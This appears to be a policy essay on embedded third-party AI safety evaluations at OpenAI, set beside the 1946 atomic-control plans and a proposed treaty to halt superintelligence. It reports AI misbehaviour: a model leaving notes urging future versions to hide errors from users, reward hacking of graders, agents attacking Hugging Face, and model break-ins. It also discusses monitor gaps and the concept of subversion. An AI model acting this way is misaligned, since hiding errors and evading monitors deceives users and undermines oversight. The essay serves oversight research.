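Apollo's agreement shows in detail how much of an assessment the company under assessment can control. *Subversion*, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the word, means that a model tries to defeat its own alignment or controls, or those of a later model. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
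2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Some evidence already counts against the first claim. Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier work that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the automated grader rewards over what users ask for. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

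Apollo could test the claim by comparing the scores of training attempts in which the model interfered with a monitor against the scores of its other attempts. Suppose the model interfered in 50 of 10,000 attempts, and those 50 scored higher on average (these numbers are also invented). That would suggest that training had been teaching subversion, even if the finished model never showed it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use, that means very little unless the monitors would have caught such attempts.

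A claim gives assessors something definite to disprove, and it fits the safety cases that OpenAI now prepares for its training runs. But nobody examines questions outside the four claims. An assessor testing these claims in June 2026 might have read many transcripts without asking why the on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choosing the claims, models and periods | Apollo and OpenAI, by agreement |
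| Supplying the evidence | OpenAI, which may withhold it for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Running the tests | Apollo, with tools and computing power from OpenAI |
| Choosing which staff Apollo can talk to | OpenAI; Apollo can suggest people |
| Using what staff say | OpenAI, unless Apollo can establish the fact independently |
| Drawing conclusions | Apollo |
| Redacting the reports | OpenAI, for confidential information |
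| Explaining what is missing | Apollo |
| Acting on the findings | OpenAI |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. But intellectual property and security are broad grounds for withholding or redacting material, and an outsider could rarely show that OpenAI had used either as a pretext.

The rule on publishing what staff say could matter a great deal. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if it can prove it by other means or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI has withheld those records for security reasons, Apollo has to ask for an attestation, which OpenAI can refuse. Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it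 limits the conclusions, but readers would not know whether the missing information was serious.

There is a case for the rule, because engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run. A report that repeated office gossip as fact would be unfair to OpenAI and of little use to anyone else.

If an engineer who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet approved. But when they ask for a particular engineer, OpenAI learns who may have something to say, so the engineer cannot give a warning in confidence.

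Apollo did get the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it considers essential and calls "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood did not have this right in their summer pilot. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not say independently what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI also had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

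### Does this count as employee-like access?

Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It is the best source on this because it negotiated the terms and has every reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI.

Others went further. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of them can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Employees show an assessor what he or she has overlooked, she said. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approve each member of the team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article disclosed.)

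Mowshowitz thought people should be glad that OpenAI was doing this with credible partners when nobody had forced it to, and should also say plainly that the company had not kept Altman's promise. Both points seem right, although California's investigation and the accord had put some pressure on OpenAI.

OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. AI companies fear that an assessor could carry their secrets to a rival, and an outsider who could read everything on Slack would learn much that has nothing to do with safety. Apollo Research says its own rules for handling secrets restrict sensitive information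 to as few people as practical.

The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse. The AI Evaluator Forum had published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, which Transluce will use to document its terms. METR had published its proposal in October, and the assurance levels were ten months old. None of these was an agreed industry standard for embedded work, but OpenAI had more detailed proposals to choose from than it suggested in its reply, and it chose to give METR less than METR had asked for.

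Narrow access also leaves the developer with an incentive to hide problems where the assessor isn't looking. In the hiding model from the first section, suppose an assessor raises the chance of discovery, *p*, from 0.2 to 0.5 in the training runs it covers, while the chance of a sanction, *q*, stays at 0.3 and the sanction, *F*, at 100. In those runs, the expected loss from hiding a problem rises from 6 to 15, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the developer does better to disclose. Elsewhere the expected loss is still 6, so the developer does better to hide. The developer knows which runs the assessor covers because it helped to choose them. If the assessor had employee-like access, the developer would be less sure where it would look next.

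OpenAI has promised to deepen access, and it and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. They have not settled the details. Outsiders will soon be able to check the promise easily by comparing the new terms with the current ones, starting with whether Transluce may publish what it finds about internal models.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

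Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Both men thought they were really fired for pressing the company on safety.

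OpenAI denied this. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company as saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that the company had not said whether it ever told the three researchers what the further misconduct was.

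Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. Employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to doubt the grounds for it. But OpenAI made the more serious accusation and gave fewer details.

The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to pull back from METR. The worst of that did not happen, as OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later, but Korbak was scathing about the terms. He wrote that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

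The dismissals make the assessors' work harder, whoever is right about them. Engineers at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and that two of them say they were dismissed for talking to outsiders. Korbak's case shows how badly an employee can need clear rules about such conversations. The approved list may help the people on it, because they have the company's permission to talk, but it does nothing for those who are not on it.

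The dismissals are also relevant to Apollo's fourth claim. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring a model's written reasoning, and Korbak says he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor it. Apollo will now investigate that question without two of the insiders who knew most about it.

### Who pays, and who can stop a training run?

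Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Press reports on the agreements do not mention whether OpenAI pays the other three. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company away from assessments of it, but this rule covers individual staff, not the organisation's own income.

Goodfire's position is unusual because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, according to Mowshowitz, who cites a report by The Information. The purchase would have given an AI company ownership of an outside assessor, whereas at TikTok the inspector, Oracle, owns part of the company it inspects.

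Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find ways of being paid that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Working without pay removes only part of this dependence. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 with better access, and OpenAI will decide whether it does. A harsh report could therefore lead a company to deny an unpaid assessor future access, which the assessor values more than a fee. But assessors also depend on their reputations, and one that approved a model shortly before a serious incident might find that nobody trusted its next report.

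No published account of the agreements describes an assessor having the power to stop a training run. Assessors share only one of the six powers, watching, and OpenAI can limit even that by refusing a request for more access.

Transluce comes closest to having a way to stop a release. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee can halt a release, though perhaps not a training run. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed a dangerous kind of deception in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

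Giving assessors direct power to stop training would also have drawbacks. A small nonprofit could halt a very expensive run on evidence that might be wrong, and the company would have a strong reason to admit only assessors it expected never to use the power. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring OpenAI to pause a run for 48 hours if an assessor reports that a monitor is not recording it. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts already works similarly.

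### Anthropic and the other signatories

Amodei made his pledge before Altman did, but in November Boise State Public Radio described Anthropic's programme only as something the company had said it would set up. Anthropic has disclosed some of its safety problems without embedded assessors, including three break-ins by its models, but this is no substitute for embedded assessors because the company chose what to disclose.

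The other signatories of the accord had promised less. The dates they agreed with the administration on 3 December make it easier to notice when a company has done nothing, but the accord sets no penalty for inaction. Meeting a date also would not show how much an auditor could see. A company could appoint an auditor on time and provide a finished model and documents, but no access to its training runs.

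## Plans for an international handover: atomic energy in 1946 and AI today

The assessors who entered OpenAI in November 2026 watch work that OpenAI runs. In 1946, five American consultants considered a similar arrangement for atomic plants, decided it would fail, and proposed that an international body run the dangerous plants instead.

The United States needed a position to take at the Atomic Energy Commission that the United Nations was setting up. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which recruited the consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, led them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist. After about seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The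 consultants had begun by looking for a way to make inspection work.

### Why inspection would fail

In 1945, most people who wanted to control the bomb thought countries should promise not to make atomic weapons but keep their own atomic plants. International inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The legality of much of the work therefore depended on what the operator intended to do with the product, and inspectors had no way to observe that intention.

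Inspectors would also have to know as much about the plants as the people running them. The operators would be making the discoveries, so a body that only inspected would fall further behind every year, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

Staffing was another problem. One plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would want such a job and expected the prying to annoy Americans as much as anyone else.

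The consultants thought that rivalry between countries mattered most. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first, even if both had signed in good faith. In the hiding model from the first section, suspicion would raise *g*, the gain from hiding, while the inspectors' ignorance would lower *p*, the chance of discovery.

### An authority that operates the plants

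The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that separated uranium. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives.

Cheating would be much easier to recognise if only the Authority could mine uranium, because anyone else's mine would break the treaty, whatever its purpose. Uranium was also the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so a country without it could not begin developing atomic energy.

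Countries and companies could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as running small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on *denatured* fuel, which contains an added substance that makes the fuel unsuitable for bombs until somebody removes it. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

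The Authority's engineers would visit the licensed reactors to give technical help, and would learn what was going on there. The consultants expected this to work far better than direct inspection. Goodfire's role at OpenAI, where the assessor also helps to improve the product, is similar but weaker, because the Authority would own the fuel and have a right to visit under the licence, so its engineers would not depend on being invited back.

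The Authority would both develop atomic energy and keep it safe. The consultants considered this an advantage, because the same people could choose designs that were easy to audit and leave a uranium deposit alone if its output would be hard to track. But an operator that promotes a technology has reasons to play down its accidents. A United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. That body would have needed its own technical experts to notice a problem the Authority chose not to report.

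The Authority also could not defend a plant against the country where it stood. The plan was to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs.

### Who would have run Oak Ridge in the meantime?

All this described the finished system, but in 1946 the important plants were American. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed and built the bombs.

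The transition would begin with governments negotiating and ratifying a charter, before any Authority existed. The Authority would then take over in stages, first raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives. The United States would release its secrets in roughly the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five.

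Barnard and colleagues did not say who would run the American plants in the interim, but they wrote that the early steps need not change how the plants ran, and they left the transfer to later negotiation. The United States would therefore have kept running them, and it could have kept making bombs until its government decided to stop or a later stage required it to. In its early days, the Authority might have set up a system to record and account for what the plants did.

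This was very close to the arrangement the consultants had just rejected. A national government would have operated dangerous plants while an outside body watched, and bookkeeping is much weaker supervision than 300 inspectors in one plant.

They had practical reasons, since moving facilities and training skilled staff takes years. They also wanted the United States to be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed halfway. Other countries could see that advantage as a threat, because they would be admitting foreign geologists and giving up control of their uranium while the Americans still had the bombs, the plants and the know-how.

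The transition had no fixed end date. The charter could set a number of years for a stage, or require the Authority to certify that it controlled raw materials before moving on. In the second case the overseer would judge whether the stage could end, unlike at OpenAI, where the operator decided when to restart. But the Authority would have depended on the United States for much of its technical knowledge. The consultants warned that if the Americans released information too cautiously, the Authority might never begin to function.

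They recognised that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan. But they thought the order was for diplomats to settle and would not affect whether the finished system worked.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch's speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the transition by stages but loosened the ownership rule. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, so it might manage a mine that it did not own. This changed little about who would be in charge of dangerous plants, because the Authority would still manage them.

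Baruch's larger change was to add punishment. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the earlier report had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted fixed penalties, which no country could veto, for violations such as seizing one of the Authority's plants. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for a long debate.

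He also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control was working and the penalties were in place. It would hand over its plants only as far as each stage required.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and only then discuss how to check that everyone was obeying. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's sequence would have put the Soviet Union under outside control while the Americans still had their bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Soviet delegates later also objected that the United States would dominate the Authority because it could count on a majority of the votes. Comsat's partners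 in Intelsat had a similar complaint in the 1960s.

The Soviet position on inspection softened a little. Letters and cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October that it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

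Stalin probably did not want an agreement. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Department of Energy found that the Americans, for their part, never considered concessions on the Authority or on the transition by stages.

The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, but Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported it from the scene on 30 December. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

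The Authority never existed, so nobody learned whether it could have run a reactor well. The plan's failure is limited evidence even about how hard it is to reach a handover, because if Stalin was determined to have a bomb, no order of steps would have satisfied him.

### A halt to superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a modern counterpart in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) as a likely cause of human extinction. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from developing superintelligence until the danger has passed, which might take decades. The two countries would initially make up its governing Executive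 Council.

The main limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor any training run above 10²² calculations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as that. People could keep using existing models.

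To enforce this, the coalition would track down the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, 16 would need about five years to reach the strict limit. The rule therefore prevents small owners from reaching that limit in any practical time. But they would reach the lower limit in about 18 days, so somebody could use unmonitored chips to complete a run that needs approval.

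Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in the monitored facilities. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the monitoring, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

The paper's main text does not name an operator for these facilities. Presumably the companies and governments that run them now would continue to do so, and the arrangement would be supervised operation on a very large scale. The table compares the draft with the two phases of the 1946 plan.

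| Question | American plants, 1946 transition | Plants under the Authority | Data centres, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines? | The United States, by implication | The Authority | No operator named in the main text |
| Who watches? | The Authority might keep accounts | A United Nations body | Inspectors, with independent checks by the United States and China |
| Who can stop them? | The United States | The Authority, unless the host country seized the plant | Coalition authorities can refuse a training run; states can use sanctions or disrupt a project |
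| When does it end? | After stages set by negotiation | It was meant to be permanent | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

Scher and colleagues leave the exact exit conditions open. They suggest a field of alignment research with years of success, wide agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. None of these is a date or a simple test, so governments would have to judge whether they had been met. Those governments would include the two with the most to gain from resuming development, although each would also have reason to fear that the other would resume first.

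The draft raises several objections, and the authors answer them.

One objection is that no government would sign such an agreement. The authors agree that the political will does not exist now. They think it would appear if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. They also propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures and adding the costly parts later.

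A halt would help authoritarian governments, because the coalition would centralise computing and monitor researchers. The paper accepts that a government could abuse these powers, but predicts a worse outcome without an agreement, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only readers who already think that superintelligence is coming soon and that someone might be able to control it.

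**Signatories could break out quickly.** A country that abandoned the agreement could start training at once because the chips would still exist. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The agreement would keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and would rely on other countries to intervene in time. Baruch faced the same problem with a plant that could yield a bomb in twelve months.

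One objection is that banning research is wrong. The ban's proponents dislike it too, but they cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² calculations could match one of 10²⁴ after a little more than four years, so limits on computing would soon have little effect. The coalition would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. It would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers, of whom there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands.

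### How many chips can go missing?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published another plan in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It combines monitored data centres with mutual auditing and public research, and aims to account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. Since the two sides would audit each other, each would presumably keep running its own machines.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. By that standard, a target of 98.5% would be far too low. If China had two million H100-equivalents (an invented number), the missing 1.5% would be 30,000 chips, which at the speed assumed above would reach the draft agreement's strict limit in about a day.

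The percentage is a better measure if the aim is to stop a secret project from overtaking the monitored ones. The monitored chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1, so the secret project would need much better methods to get ahead. Public research would make such an advantage less likely, because everyone would know the best published methods. But it would also let the secret project use them, which is one reason the draft agreement prohibits the research altogether.

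### When the state is both operator and overseer

A 2025 report on safety features for a government-run AGI project assumes a third arrangement, in which the state builds and runs the system itself. The state would then both operate and oversee the system, so outsiders might be unable to check how it was used, as happened with Claude at the Pentagon. Scher and colleagues' concern about a handful of people controlling a superintelligence applies to officials as much as to executives.

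A government could reduce this problem by splitting the work between agencies. One might run the system while another, which answers to the legislature, keeps the logs and has the power to stop it. But both would still work for the same state, so the split would do little to reassure other countries. Barnard and colleagues wrote in 1946 that as long as all the plants were in the United States, other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

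### Has verification answered the argument of 1946?

The consultants proposed international operation as a way to reduce inspection to a manageable size. If technology can do this instead, a company or a government might be able to keep running its own data centres under supervision.

AI chips might be controlled in a similar way, because they are specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. A rule against keeping more than 16 chips outside a monitored facility would work much like the 1946 plan's ban on private uranium mines. An inspector who found 500 chips in an unmonitored warehouse would know the rule had been broken without having to ask what the chips were for.

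Inspectors at a monitored facility have to determine what its chips are doing, since the same chips can run a model that answers customers' questions or train a new one. Scher and colleagues say that remote methods of doing this are at an early stage, so their plan starts with physical access.

The history of denatured fuel is a reason to be cautious about relying on a technology before it works. The consultants based much of their licensing scheme on denatured fuel, but within three months Baruch was warning that the public had overestimated it as a safety measure. Twenty-five years later, nobody had shown that it worked in practice. The draft agreement is more careful, because its inspectors would be in place before anyone relied on the new chips.

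The ban on research is harder to reconcile with the 1946 argument. The consultants wanted the Authority to lead the field, including in atomic explosives, so that it would recognise new dangers first. They thought a ban on further study would be hard to enforce and dangerous in itself. Scher and colleagues would instead halt progress in the field so that inspectors had less to keep up with. They reply, in effect, that leading the field is too dangerous with AI because nobody, including an international body, knows how to control a superintelligence.

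Both sides have a point. The physics of uranium was unlikely to change, so a well-informed Authority could hope to stay ahead of anyone who cheated. In AI, one clever method might make 16 chips as useful as 1,600, and a body that had stopped doing research might not recognise it. But a body that kept building more capable systems might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The ban would also bring back the need for officials to keep track of what scientists were working on, one of the burdens the consultants had expected from inspection.

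Even perfect monitoring of chips would reveal only part of what a self-interested operator does. It can show how much computing the operator used and perhaps whether it went into training, but not whether a permitted model deceives its users or whether staff ignored an alarm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of finished models, and a monitor that looked only for forbidden training would probably have classed that as ordinary use. To catch such a failure, an overseer needs the logs, the transcripts and people who understand them. The American government's small testing centre fell far short of the 1946 requirement that the overseer know as much as the operator.

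The order of the steps may be easier to agree on than it was in 1946. Only one side had the plants and the bombs then, so whatever the order, one country had to give up something before it could be sure of the other. Today the United States and China both have large AI data centres, so inspectors could enter sites in both countries on the same day. The United States would still give up more, since by Scher and colleagues' estimate it is about six months ahead. A government that had hidden chips before the inspectors arrived would gain from the exchange, so the search for existing chips would have to begin before either side relied on the inspections.
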